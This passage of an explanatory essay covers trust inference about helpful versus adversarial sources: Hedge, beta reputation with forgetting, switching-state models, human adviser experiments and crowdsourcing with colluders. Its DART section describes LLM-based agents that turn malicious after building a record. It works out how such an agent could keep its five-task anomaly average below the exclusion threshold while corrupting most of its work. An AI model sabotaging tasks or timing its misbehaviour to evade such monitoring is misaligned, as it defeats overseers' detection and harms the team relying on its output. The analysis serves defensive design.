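The limit on regret holds however the sources behave, as long as they can't foresee the predictor's random choices. They may lie, coordinate, change their habits or know the predictor's weights. This makes a correctly scaled Hedge attractive when nobody knows what adversaries will do.

*Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles, 2019) tested the idea in a simulated marketplace where one buyer chose among ten sellers with the help of 100 advisers. Some advisers badmouthed good sellers, praised bad ones or gave random ratings. The paper's method averages the advisers' ratings, weighting advisers as Hedge does. It matched or beat four more complicated systems in the vast majority of settings, and it needed far less computation or memory than the best of them. It also keeps separate weights for each seller, so an adviser who lies about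 only one seller loses influence only over the buyer's opinion of that seller.

The guarantee has several gaps that matter with adversaries:

- It is only relative. If the best of ten coworkers is wrong 450 times in 1,000, the predictor may be wrong 484 times.
- It counts loss in units of the worst possible error. If one kind of mistake destroys the machine, a regret of 34 could mean 34 destroyed machines.
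- It compares losses in the rounds as they actually occurred. If the predictor offends a coworker who then gives bad advice for the rest of the year, the bad advice counts against the coworker, and regret doesn't include what the predictor lost by being rude.
- It requires the predictor to find out how good each source's advice was, and standard Hedge learns nothing from rounds in which the answer stays hidden.

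Hedge also treats a coworker who lies the same as one who is incompetent. A coworker who is wrong every time soon has almost no weight, although anyone who noticed the pattern could do the opposite of what they say. The predictor can fix this by adding, for each coworker, an imaginary one who always gives the opposite opinion. A consistent saboteur then becomes as useful as an honest expert. Adding these opposites doubles the number of sources to 20 but raises the limit on regret only from 34 to 39.

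Like simple counting, Hedge has no hidden variable that links a coworker's record on spare parts to their behavior in a new situation.

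## How much should old conduct count when intentions can change?

Most of the methods described so far treat an agent's type as fixed, so an action from the first round counts as much as one from the last. The sum posterior does allow for change, but it estimates how often each type occurs, not which one the partner has now. A partner that helped for a month may since have quarreled with the predictor, taken money from a competitor, or found the chance to do harm that it had been waiting for. To detect such a change, the predictor has to give evidence less weight as it ages.

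### A score that is slow to fall

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for people who trade with strangers online:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

"Good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad acts in the agent's record. Adding 1 and 2 has the same effect as adding one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act, so an agent with no record starts at 0.5 and a short record can't produce an extreme score. The score is the average of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate of good conduct is, given the record. It estimates how likely the next act is to be good but doesn't identify the agent's motive.

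After 40 good acts, a partner's score is 41/42, or 0.98. If the partner then commits five bad acts in a row, the score falls only to 41/47, or 0.87. That is still higher than the 0.75 of the partner who delivered eight tools out of ten, although few people would now choose the first partner over the second. It would take 40 bad acts in a row to bring the score down to 0.5.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. Before adding a new act, the predictor multiplies the good and bad totals by this factor. With a factor of 0.9, each past act loses a tenth of its weight per round, so 40 good acts give a total of only 9.85. After five bad acts, the good total is 5.82 and the bad total is 4.10. The score is then 6.82/11.92, or 0.57, and two more bad acts bring it below one half.

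Forgetting also limits how much trust a good partner can earn. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past acts add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which never exceeds 10. A perfect partner's score therefore stays below 11/12, or about 0.92, and a thousand good acts raise it hardly more than thirty do.

### When does forgetting help?

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out how large the resulting errors are, assuming that the agent follows a *hidden Markov model*. Such an agent is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own probability of a good act. After every round it may move to another state, with a probability that depends only on its current state.

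Their example has four states, in which the agent acts well 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. Their formula gives the following typical errors, in percentage points, for a predictor that uses a long record to estimate the probability that the next act is good:

| Chance that the agent stays in its state | No forgetting | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 90% | 33 | 25 | 19 |
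| 99% | 38 | 15 | 19 |
| 100% | 0 | 9 | 19 |

Forgetting helps only in the middle rows. If an agent never changes state, every past act is relevant, so discarding any of them wastes information. When an agent changes state in most rounds, its latest acts are nearly useless for predicting what it will do next, and the predictor does best to rely on the long-run average. In the middle rows, the best forgetting factor depends on how long a state tends to last, and a poor choice can make predictions much worse.

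ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from other researchers, which sets the factor to 1 − 1/m if the agent's behavior is expected to stay the same for about m rounds. A factor of 0.9 would suit an agent whose behavior changes about every ten rounds. But m is seldom known. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) instead adjusts the factor automatically based on how changeable the agent's behavior has been.

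### A flag that can switch

A forgetting factor weakens all the evidence but doesn't specify what might have changed. The predictor can be more specific by using a hidden Markov model in which the hidden state is the helpfulness flag. Suppose that the flag switches between rounds with probability h. The predictor then takes two steps in each round:

1. In the *predict step*, it allows for a switch since the last round:

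   P(adversarial now) = (1 − h) × P(adversarial before) + h × P(helpful before)

2. In the *update step*, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new action, as before.

Suppose the predictor assigns a 99% probability to its partner being helpful, and the partner then refuses to hand over a tool, which an adversarial partner is four times as likely to do as a helpful one. If types are fixed, the refusal raises the odds that the partner is adversarial from 1/99 to 4/99, a probability of about 4%. If the partner's type can switch between observations with a probability of 0.05, the probability that it is adversarial rises from 1% to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or 5.9%, even before the refusal. The refusal then multiplies the odds of 0.063 by 4, which gives a probability of about 20%. This is about five times as high as with fixed types because the partner may have changed since it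 built its good record.

With no new evidence, the predict step moves the belief toward 50%. At h = 0.05, the distance from 50% shrinks by a tenth each round, as does the weight of old acts under a forgetting factor of 0.9. The predictor can also use a different switching probability for each direction. If partners who turn against it seldom turn back, the belief should drift toward suspicion.

The choice of h matters most after a long good record. The next table starts from a 10% prior and shows the probability that the partner is adversarial after 40 assists and then one, two or three refusals. As before, a helpful partner assists 90% of the time and an adversarial one 60%:

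| Assumed chance of a switch per round | After 40 assists | After 1 refusal | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 34% | 68% |
| 5% | 9% | 38% | 72% | 90% |

A predictor that assumes the partner's intentions never change needs 14 refusals in a row before it rates the partner as more likely adversarial than helpful. A real adversary would still assist 60% of the time, so reaching that point would take about 59 rounds.

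The predictor that assumes a 5% chance of switching reacts after two refusals, but it still assigns a 9% probability that a partner who always assists is adversarial. The 99% confidence in the earlier example would therefore have to come from stronger evidence than assists. This predictor also raises many false alarms. Two refusals within five rounds push that probability above 50%, and a helpful partner who refuses a tenth of the time will do that about once every 40 rounds. At a 1% chance of switching, crossing 50% takes about three refusals in five rounds, which a helpful partner produces only once in a few hundred rounds.

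### Learning how fast intentions change

The predictor could avoid choosing a rate in advance by estimating it from the partner's behavior. The *Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* does this by tracking three quantities at once. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, applied it to people who receive advice from someone who may want to mislead them. The levels are:

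1. **The accuracy of this piece of advice.** It is either right (1) or wrong (0), and the person finds out which when the outcome appears.
2. **The adviser's tendency to advise well.** This is a number x₂ that can take any value. The probability of good advice is 1 / (1 + exp(−x₂)), so x₂ = 0 means 50% and x₂ = 2.2 means 90%. The tendency takes a random step up or down after every round.
3. **The volatility of that tendency.** A third number, x₃, sets how large the steps on the second level are. Their variance is exp(κx₃ + ω), where ω sets a person's baseline and κ sets how strongly volatility affects it. x₃ also takes random steps, so an adviser can be steady for a while and then become erratic.

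The steps follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which gives the filter its name. An adviser who turns hostile appears as a fall in x₂, and one who keeps changing sides appears as a rise in x₃. The filter has no separate variable that marks the adviser as helpful or hostile.

After each outcome, the filter corrects its beliefs from the bottom up. Each correction is proportional to the *prediction error*, the difference between what happened and what the person expected. On the second level the rule is:

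change in x₂ = (outcome − predicted probability) / (precision of the belief about x₂)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a confident person changes their mind less. Expecting x₂ to be volatile lowers the precision and makes the correction larger. Suppose someone thinks an adviser is 90% likely to be right, with a variance of 0.25 in their belief about x₂, and the advice turns out to be wrong. Their estimate falls to 88% if they expect x₂ to take small steps, with a variance of 0.02, and to 77% if they expect steps with a variance of 1.

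The third level then compares how far the belief about x₂ has moved with how far the person expected it to move. In the small-step case, wrong advice produces an error signal about nine times as large as right advice does, and in the opposite direction. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, as the person expects, these signals nearly cancel and the volatility estimate barely changes. A cluster of mistakes raises the estimate, and the person then learns faster from the advice that follows.

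### An adviser whose interests shift

Diaconescu and colleagues tested whether people learn this way with 16 pairs of men who had never met. One man in each pair was the player and the other the adviser, and they sat across from each other for 192 trials. In each trial, the player bet on whether a lottery would come out blue or green. He saw a pie chart with the true odds, which were 75:25, 65:35 or 55:45 in favor of one color. The adviser received a hint about the result that was right 80% of the time, then held up a blue or green card as his recommendation.

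The player gained a point for a correct bet and lost one for a wrong or missed bet. Both men's bonuses depended on the player's final score:

| | Bonus of 10 Swiss francs | Bonus of 20 Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Player | More than 65 points | More than 115 points |
| Adviser | Player ends with 95 to 110 points | Player ends with 35 to 50 points |

These payments made the adviser's interests shift during the game. At first he had reason to help, because he would get no bonus unless the player reached 35 points. Once the player was between 35 and 50, the adviser had reason to mislead him and keep him there. If the player saw through this and escaped, the adviser's best remaining option was to help him reach 95 and then mislead him again. The player couldn't see the adviser's target ranges, but he knew that the adviser had his own incentives and might change his intentions.

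Each pair also played a control version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his card from one of six decks. Each deck's cards were right either 80% or 20% of the time, and the player could see which deck the card came from. The advice still varied in quality, but the adviser could no longer intend to help or mislead.

The researchers compared 12 models of how the players made their choices. The models combined four accounts of learning and choosing with three sources of information: the advice, the pie chart, or both. The four accounts were:

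- the full filter, with choices that become more random when the adviser seems volatile;
- the full filter, with a fixed amount of randomness in choices;
- a filter with volatility held constant;
- the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard model of learning in which a person always corrects a fixed fraction of the prediction error.

The Rescorla-Wagner model is equivalent to a fixed forgetting factor, so the comparison also tested whether people forget at a constant rate.

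The full filter with volatility-dependent choices and both sources of information had an estimated 78% probability of being the model behind a randomly chosen player's decisions, and no other model reached 5%. Players seem to have tracked both how good the advice was and how changeable the adviser was, and they relied on their judgment of the advice more when the adviser seemed steady.

The winning model also predicted data that the researchers had not used to fit it. Eight times during the game, players rated the adviser as helpful, misleading or uninformative, and these ratings agreed with the model's estimates of the advice. Estimates from the Rescorla-Wagner model did not predict the ratings. Two of the winning model's parameters, κ and ω, explained half of the variation in players' scores on a questionnaire about empathy and perspective-taking. The questionnaire result needs replication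 because the study had only 16 players.

The parameters also reflected the strategies the advisers later described. Nine of the 16 had switched between helping and misleading, much as the payments encouraged them to. Four had helped throughout, and their advice was right 85% of the time. The other three had tried to confuse the player from the start, and their advice was right 56% of the time. By the model's estimates, players with helpful advisers treated intentions as more stable and gave the advice more weight, while players whose advisers switched showed a stronger link between volatility and learning. Only the three confusing advisers earned the larger bonus. Their players rightly gave the advice little weight, but then had only the pie chart to rely on.

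### What did tracking the adviser gain?

Players bet correctly 73% of the time on average. They would have been right about 65% of the time by always betting on the larger slice of the pie, and 74% of the time by always following the advice, although an adviser who noticed a player doing so could have exploited it. Players may have done no better than the advice partly because they gave it less weight than the pie chart (0.39, where 0.5 would be equal), even though the advice was more informative on average.

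In the control game, players were right only 64% of the time, about as often as if they had used the pie chart alone. They gave the cards even less weight, 0.28. Yet a deck that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because the player can bet against it. People apparently found it easier to learn from a person with changing motives than from decks with constant but unknown accuracy.

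The control game also limits what the experiment shows about intentions. Models that track volatility did best there too, so people don't use this kind of learning only for other people's motives. But players used the volatility estimate differently in the two games. The model in which choices depend on volatility clearly beat the one with fixed randomness only when the adviser was real.

None of the 12 models included a variable that switches between helpful and adversarial, so the experiment can't show whether people think an adviser's intentions change gradually or all at once. The models also leave out the player's reasoning about how the adviser reasons. A player who guessed the adviser's target ranges could have predicted a switch before seeing any bad advice.

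### Suspicion that outlasts the cause

Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, repeated the task with 43 people while recording electrical activity from their scalps. The advice came from videos of advisers in the earlier face-to-face game, so everyone could receive the same sequence. The advice was mostly helpful for the first 34 of 170 trials, changed often for the next 102, and was helpful again for the last 34.

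The researchers compared the original filter with a version in which the volatility estimate drifts toward a personal baseline, regardless of the evidence. The new version was clearly better, and it best described an estimated 78% of participants. On average, the baseline was higher than the participants' starting estimate, so they tended to see the adviser as increasingly changeable.

The recordings fit this pattern. Brain responses to outcomes in the first stable phase differed from those in both later phases, but the researchers found no difference between the volatile phase and the final stable one. Participants may have remained wary after the adviser became reliable again. Charlton and colleagues also raise the possibility that 34 trials were too few for participants to notice the improvement.

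The filter also predicts an order of events, because the brain must register whether the advice was right before it can calculate how surprising a change in the adviser's tendency is. Signals related to errors about the advice peaked 445 milliseconds after the outcome, and signals related to errors about volatility peaked later, at 535 milliseconds, as predicted. But a signal for the precision of the volatility estimate, which should have come last, appeared at about 320 milliseconds.

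Volatility can look like ordinary noise to any predictor. An adviser who is right 60% of the time at random and one who alternates between honest and dishonest spells can produce similar short records. Charlton and colleagues used real advisers' choices, so they could not vary volatility and noise independently, and they warn that some of their effects may reflect learning about noise. In the workshop, the first adviser corresponds to a clumsy partner and the second to a partner who changes sides. The order of the mistakes is the main clue for telling them apart, and a simple count does not record it.

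Mistaking noise for changing intentions may do serious harm. *Models of persecutory delusions* (Diaconescu, Hauke and Borgwardt, 2019) proposes that delusions of persecution begin when a person gives too much weight to each surprise, so that others seem unpredictable. The person may then adopt an extreme explanation and hold it so confidently that contrary evidence no longer changes their mind. In the paper's example, a customer falls ill after eating bread that the baker recommended, and first concludes that the baker knows nothing about bread. After another bad loaf, the customer decides that the baker is a poisoner, and from then on even good bread seems to confirm it. The paper offers this account as a hypothesis for future tests.

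### Software that reconsiders its advisers

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) built the switching idea into software agents that receive suggestions about what to do next. The agent considers five types of suggester, which differ in how reliably they recommend the best action. A number λ sets this reliability, as k did in the inverse-planning formula. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 0 picks among them at random, and one with λ = 1 recommends the best 67% of the time. At λ = 10 it almost always recommends the best.

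The agent updates its belief about λ after every suggestion. One version of the agent assumed that λ never changes, and another assumed that it changes with a probability of 0.05 per step. The main test was Tag, a game in which the agent has to catch a moving target. When the researchers lowered the quality of the suggestions partway through, the version that allowed for change soon recovered, while the other followed bad suggestions for much longer.

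Allowing for change cost little when the suggestions were free and their quality was actually constant. In a task where the agent looks for valuable rocks, it lowered the average reward from 23.6 to 23.3 with a mediocre suggester and made no difference with a good one. The cost was much larger when the agent had to spend a turn asking for each suggestion. The table shows what happened in Tag when the suggester was useless throughout:

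| Agent | Requests per game | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | −10.8 |
| Assumes quality is fixed | 0.3 | −11.3 |
| Assumes quality can change | 5.8 | −12.6 |

The agent that assumed the suggester's quality was fixed soon stopped asking it for suggestions. The agent that assumed quality could change kept wasting turns checking whether the suggester had improved. A predictor that gives less weight to older conduct also discounts past sabotage, so it will keep giving a saboteur new chances.

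In another test, the agent could ask only once per game. Games lasted 32 steps on average. With a switching probability of 0.05, the belief takes about 33 steps to return most of the way to its uninformed state, so the agent forgot much of what it had learned about the suggester before it could ask again. A switching probability that works well with constant feedback can be far too high when feedback is rare.

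Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest tying changes in quality to identifiable events, such as a new operator or a hardware fault. The predictor in the workshop could do the same by using a low switching probability on ordinary days and a higher one after an argument or a pay cut. It could then react quickly when a change is likely and raise fewer false alarms the rest of the time.

These suggesters shared the agent's goal, and the worst type on the list gave random advice. Modeling an adversarial suggester would require a negative λ, which makes the worst actions the most likely recommendations. Without such a type, the agent can learn to ignore a saboteur but not to do the opposite of what it recommends.

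### Agents that turn bad in round 30

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested a reputation system on agents that turn hostile partway through. DART assigns tasks to a team of AI agents built on language models, checks their work and updates their reputations. One simulation had 19 honest agents and three malicious ones, Alpha, Beta and Gamma. The malicious agents behaved well for 29 rounds. From round 30, Alpha corrupted 70% of its work, Beta 100% and Gamma 60%.

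After each task, DART gives the agent an anomaly score between 0 and 1, based mainly on whether the task failed, how good the output was and whether it passed verification. DART permanently excludes any agent whose average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. A five-task window is an extreme form of forgetting because it ignores all earlier tasks.

DART excluded Beta after 2 rounds, Alpha after 11 and Gamma after 20, and it excluded no honest agents. The team's success rate fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% afterward. The agents that mixed in more good work lasted longer, as did the careful adversaries in the workshop.

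Beta's early good behavior may not have been a hard test for DART, though. Its reputation was 0.50 when the attack began, the same as the starting score, so it seems to have earned little or no extra trust. The result is better evidence of how fast DART detects bad work than of how it handles a highly trusted agent that turns adversarial.

Kumal and colleagues also measured the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms in separate simulations. With a window of 3 tasks, detection took 6.1 rounds on average, compared with 48 rounds for a window of 20. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut detection time to 7.3 rounds, but DART then wrongly excluded 13.2% of honest agents, which would be two or three of the 19. Thresholds of 0.55 or more eliminated these mistakes, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds. Because exclusion is permanent, the team never regains an honest agent it wrongly excludes,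 while slower detection only gives an adversary more time to do damage. A system that checked suspects more closely instead of excluding them could use a lower threshold.

The researchers did not test adversaries that know the threshold, and they acknowledge that such agents might evade it. Evasion seems easy. If an agent fully corrupts three tasks out of five and does the other two almost perfectly, the average is about 0.6, which is below the limit. By repeating the same five-task pattern, the agent could avoid exclusion indefinitely while doing as much bad work as Gamma, which DART excluded after 20 rounds. Its reputation would still suffer, however, and DART's output checks might block its work.

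## Can helpfulness be judged when the truth is seldom revealed?

A predictor that asks for a hammer can see whether it gets one. If it asks for information instead, it may never learn whether the answer was right, so it can't keep a record of good and bad acts. This problem didn't arise with Hedge or in the experiments with human advisers because the correct answer appeared after every round.

Suppose the machine contains a bearing that is either sound or cracked, and the predictor can't see it without taking the machine apart. The partner repeatedly holds a vibration meter against the casing and reports "sound" or "cracked" after each reading. Each reading has an independent 75% chance of being right. A helpful partner passes the readings on, and an adversarial one reverses them. The predictor hears only the reports, so it has to infer the state of the bearing and the partner's type together.

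### Updating two beliefs at once

The predictor gives a probability to every combination of state and type, and updates all of them after each report:

new P(state, type) ∝ P(report | state, type) × old P(state, type)

If it starts with a 50% probability that the bearing is cracked and a 90% probability that the partner is helpful, one report of "cracked" has this effect:

| Bearing | Partner | Before | P("cracked") | After |
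|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | Helpful | 45% | 0.75 | 67.5% |
| Cracked | Adversarial | 5% | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Sound | Helpful | 45% | 0.25 | 22.5% |
| Sound | Adversarial | 5% | 0.75 | 7.5% |

After the report, the predictor's probability that the bearing is cracked has changed to 70%, the sum of the first two rows. Its probability that the partner is helpful is the sum of the first and third rows, which is still 90%.

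A surprising report changes the predictor's beliefs about both the crack and the partner. If the predictor had started with only a 10% probability of a crack, the same report would have raised that to 21% and lowered the probability that the partner is helpful from 90% to 79%. A helpful partner who reports something unexpected therefore loses some trust, even if the report is true.

### Why reports alone can't settle the question

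More reports might be expected to resolve the uncertainty, but there is a simple proof that they can't. Take a record with *a* reports of "cracked" and *b* reports of "sound", and compare two explanations:

1. The bearing is cracked and the source is right with probability q. Each "cracked" is then a correct report, with probability q, and each "sound" is an error, with probability 1 − q. The probability of the whole record is qᵃ(1 − q)ᵇ.
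2. The bearing is sound and the source is right with probability 1 − q. Each "cracked" is now an error, with probability 1 − (1 − q) = q, and each "sound" is correct, with probability 1 − q. The probability of the record is again qᵃ(1 − q)ᵇ.

The likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible record, so no record changes the odds between the two explanations. If the odds start even, they are still even after a million reports. The combination of state and type is therefore not identifiable.

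The reports do rule out the other two combinations. If 30 of 40 reports are "cracked", a helpful partner with a cracked bearing is about 3.5 billion times as likely to have produced them as a helpful partner with a sound one. That leaves these odds in favor of a crack:

P(cracked) × P(helpful) : P(sound) × P(adversarial)

All four numbers are priors. A predictor that starts at 50% for the crack and 90% for the partner being helpful ends up at 90% for the crack, however many reports it receives from the partner. If it starts at 10% for the crack and the same 90% for the partner, it ends up at 50% for both.

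The same problem arises if the partner reports on a new bearing each time. If half the bearings are cracked, helpful and adversarial partners both report "cracked" half the time. But if the predictor knows that only 10% are cracked, it should expect "cracked" in 30% of reports from a helpful partner and in 70% from one that reverses the readings. An adversary that knows this can avoid detection if it says "cracked" at random 30% of the time.

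### What can break the tie?

Occasional feedback is the most direct solution. Suppose half of the bearings are cracked, and the predictor opens one in ten, chosen at random. Each report that proves right triples the odds that the partner is helpful, and each that proves wrong cuts them to a third. Starting from even odds, the predictor needs about six checks on average, or about 60 bearings, to become 95% sure that a helpful partner is helpful. It can then make better use of the reports on the bearings it doesn't open. The predictor's choice of bearings must be unpredictable, because otherwise an adversary could tell the truth about only the ones it will open.

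A partner known to lie consistently is as informative as a truthful one with the same meter, as with the blindfolded adviser's decks that were right only 20% of the time. This is true only when there are two possible answers. If one of four bearings is cracked, an infallible helper can identify it, while a liar known to always name a sound one rules out only that bearing.

*Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that when senders choose their messages strategically, a receiver is sometimes better off when it is unsure whether the sender knows the truth.

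Without feedback, the predictor can still rely on a prior that most sources help, or compare several sources. The prior is reasonable if most sources are helpful, but it limits how sure the predictor can become, as the bearing example shows.

### Four kinds of news station

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn about a source and the world at the same time. Participants imagined living on an alien planet where, in each trial, either a blue or a green policy was better, with equal probability. A news station showed them which policy each of five experts endorsed. Participants then used a slider to indicate which policy they thought was better and how sure they were.

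There were four stations, and participants knew only that stations might differ in how informative or biased they were. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule for someone who already knows the station's type:

| Station | Expert endorses blue when blue is better | Expert endorses blue when green is better | P(blue is better) if 3 of 5 endorse blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% |
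| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% | 19% |

The blue-biased station is the most complicated because the learner needs two probabilities that its experts are right, one for when blue is better and another for when green is better. The experts nearly always endorse blue when blue is better, so two dissenters out of five are strong evidence for green.

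In the first experiment, 123 American adults completed 28 trials with each station, seeing after each one which policy was better, followed by six test trials without feedback. With the opposite station, they began at chance, but by the end they were reversing its advice and were almost as accurate as with the helpful one. They relied much less on the random station but still treated it as slightly helpful. With the blue-biased station, three blue endorsements left them close to undecided on average, when they should have favored green. Most participants seem not to have noticed the bias.

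Schulz and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to each participant's answers. On average, the fitted models started with a 60% probability that an expert is right, so participants leaned toward trust before they had any evidence. Participants did not learn reliably faster from evidence that a station was helpful than from evidence that it wasn't. This is a small piece of evidence against the common idea that trust is hard to build and easy to lose, at least for abstract news stations.

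The second experiment, with 111 new participants, better resembled situations where the truth is seldom revealed. Participants saw the opinions of a second panel of five experts instead of the answer. They knew that each of these experts was right 75% of the time. At that accuracy, a majority of the panel was right in about 90% of trials.

This change hurt people's performance a lot, though it would have hurt an ideal learner's only a little. In the first half of their trials with the opposite station, people did worse than chance because they believed it. By the second half they had improved only to chance, which suggests that most were ignoring the station instead of reversing its advice. They showed no reliable sign of detecting the blue bias. Their estimated starting trust was also higher, at 68%. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people rely more on their priors when learning is hard.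 However, their model has nine partly overlapping parameters, so some of the difference could reflect slower learning.

Participants also rated how much they trusted each station and how much it improved their decisions. The opposite station received the lowest trust ratings, but its ratings for improving decisions were significantly higher than its trust ratings. The two ratings were about equal for the other three stations. Some participants evidently understood that a station that lies can be useful even if they don't trust it.

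### Learning from sources that deserve no weight

People in these experiments had to discover which stations were worthless. In two studies from 2026, participants were told outright which information was worthless and still had trouble ignoring it.

In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) asked 204 people to choose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid out 75% and 25% of the time. Participants never saw the real outcome. Instead, one of three computerized agents told them whether they had won, and stars showed how often that agent told the truth: always for three stars, 75% of the time for two and 50% for one. The researchers explained these rates and quizzed participants on them beforehand.

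The one-star agent lied half the time, so its reports were no more informative than a coin flip. Yet participants were about five percentage points more likely to choose the same machine again after this agent reported a win than after it reported a loss. A Bayesian model could reproduce this only by assuming that people treated the agent as truthful about 58% of the time. The researchers had told participants how often the agent lied but not that this made its reports equivalent to random ones, which may explain part of the effect. The effect appeared in only one of the study's two experiments.

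Two other biases appeared in both. Participants learned more from the fully truthful agent if an unreliable one had just reported on the same pair of machines. They also favored good news more strongly, relative to how much they learned overall, when an agent was unreliable. In the main experiment, they learned from the wins the two lying agents reported, but showed no clear sign of learning from the losses. A general habit of repeating choices could explain some of this, though apparently not all.

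Participants also seem to have judged whether individual reports were true, as joint inference requires. Suppose someone thinks a machine pays out 75% of the time and hears about it from an agent who is truthful 75% of the time. A reported win is 90% likely to be true (0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25)), while a reported loss is only 50% likely to be true. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that people learned more from reports that were more likely to be true by this calculation. This sensible habit could make a worthless source harder to ignore. If the one-star agent reports a win on the same machine, the report is 75% likely to be true, but only because the machine usually pays out, so the report adds no evidence.

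In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) removed the need for learning by telling participants how reliable each source was. In five online experiments with 140 people in total, participants saw six sources predict whether the correct color was red or blue, with a percentage above each prediction showing how likely that source was to be right. Sources labeled 50% influenced choices as if they were right 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the experiment. The exact figures, though not the direction of the bias, depend on an assumption about how randomly people choose.

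Participants also made poor use of sources that were usually wrong. The next table compares two of the experiments, with 32 people each. The weights show how strongly one more prediction of a color from a source pushed people toward choosing that color:

| Experiment with sources that are usually right | Weight | Experiment with sources that are usually wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% label | 1.73 | 35% label | −0.66 |
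| 55% label | 0.72 | 45% label | −0.08 |
| 50% label | 0.34 | 50% label | 0.28 |

The two sources in each of the first two rows are equally informative, so their weights should be equal in size and opposite in sign. But people reversed the advice of the unreliable sources only weakly, and a source labeled 50% influenced them more than one labeled 45%. They chose the correct color 64% of the time in the first experiment and 58% in the second.

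Ota and colleagues asked people how much a source had influenced them. People could report some of the influence of the 50% sources, but being aware of it did not prevent it. If a predictor passes reports on to a person, leaving out the worthless ones may therefore protect that person more than adding a warning label.

### Judging sources by how often they agree

When several sources report on the same questions, the predictor can compare them with one another instead of with the truth. Suppose three coworkers inspect the same long series of bearings, and their errors are independent. Give each coworker a skill score s, equal to twice the probability of being right minus 1. A coworker who is always right has a score of 1, one who guesses has 0, and one who is always wrong has −1. For any two coworkers j and k:

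2 × P(j and k agree) − 1 = sⱼ × sₖ

If they agree in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the first coworker's score:

s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So s₁ is 0.8, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other scores. Without opening any bearings, the predictor has inferred that the coworkers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

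But s₁ could also be −0.8. All three scores would then be negative, and the coworkers would be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The original ambiguity now applies to the group as a whole. The predictor can resolve it by assuming that the coworkers are better than chance on average, which is a version of the prior that most sources help. This assumption still allows for a single liar, whom the predictor can identify because they disagree with the others more often than not.

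Colluding adversaries are harder to detect because their errors aren't independent. Three saboteurs who agree on their answers beforehand look like three experts who agree because they are right. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) studies this problem for online workers who label data. It adds a term to the agreement formula for each pair of workers, which measures how correlated their errors are. Ten workers give 45 agreement rates but 55 unknowns (10 accuracies and 45 pair terms), so without further assumptions many different answers fit the data.

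The paper's solution is to assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers are better than chance, make errors independently of everyone else, and each have an error rate that stays the same across tasks. The predictor doesn't need to know who they are. Among ten workers, at least seven must meet these conditions, so up to three can be adversaries who behave in any way. Among 100, at least 52 must meet them, so up to 48 can be adversaries. Under this assumption, only one set of error rates fits the true agreement rates.

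Having only half of the workers behave this way is not enough. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case with two equal groups in which the agreement rates fit two explanations. In one, the first group is accurate and independent while the second is much less accurate, and in the other, the groups swap roles. Every worker is better than chance in both explanations, so an assumption about average accuracy doesn't rule out either one.

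Even with enough honest workers, the guarantee requires a lot of data. The bound on the error in a worker's estimated error rate shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, and that error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the bound can therefore take 256 times as many tasks. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical results may be much better. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, approach the problem by reconstructing a table of products like sⱼ × sₖ when some entries are missing and others are wrong by unknown and arbitrarily large amounts.

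A worker who violates the assumption isn't necessarily hostile. For example, two honest coworkers who share a faulty meter will make the same mistakes and can appear to be colluding.

### Liars, guessers and people with a different definition

An estimated error rate doesn't reveal why a source is wrong. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, tried to separate dishonesty from ignorance. In their most detailed model, a source knows the answer with probability D and is honest with probability H. It gives the right answer if it is both informed and honest, chooses a lie if it is informed but dishonest, and guesses if it is uninformed:

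P(right answer) = H × D + (1 − D) × P(lucky guess)

The method starts with provisional values for H and D and uses them to estimate which claims are true. It then uses those estimates to revise H and D, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

The formula implies that a source must know something to be wrong more often than a guesser. On questions with two equally likely answers, a guesser is right half the time. A source that is right only 30% of the time must often know the right answer and give the wrong one.

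Even a pattern of informed errors doesn't prove bad intentions. Pasternack and Roth describe Wikipedia editors who list the population of a whole metropolitan area when the accepted figure covers only the city. Their model classifies these editors as liars because they are consistently wrong in an informed way, though they may just be using a different definition. In the workshop, a coworker who calls every worn bearing "cracked" would look like a liar for the same reason.

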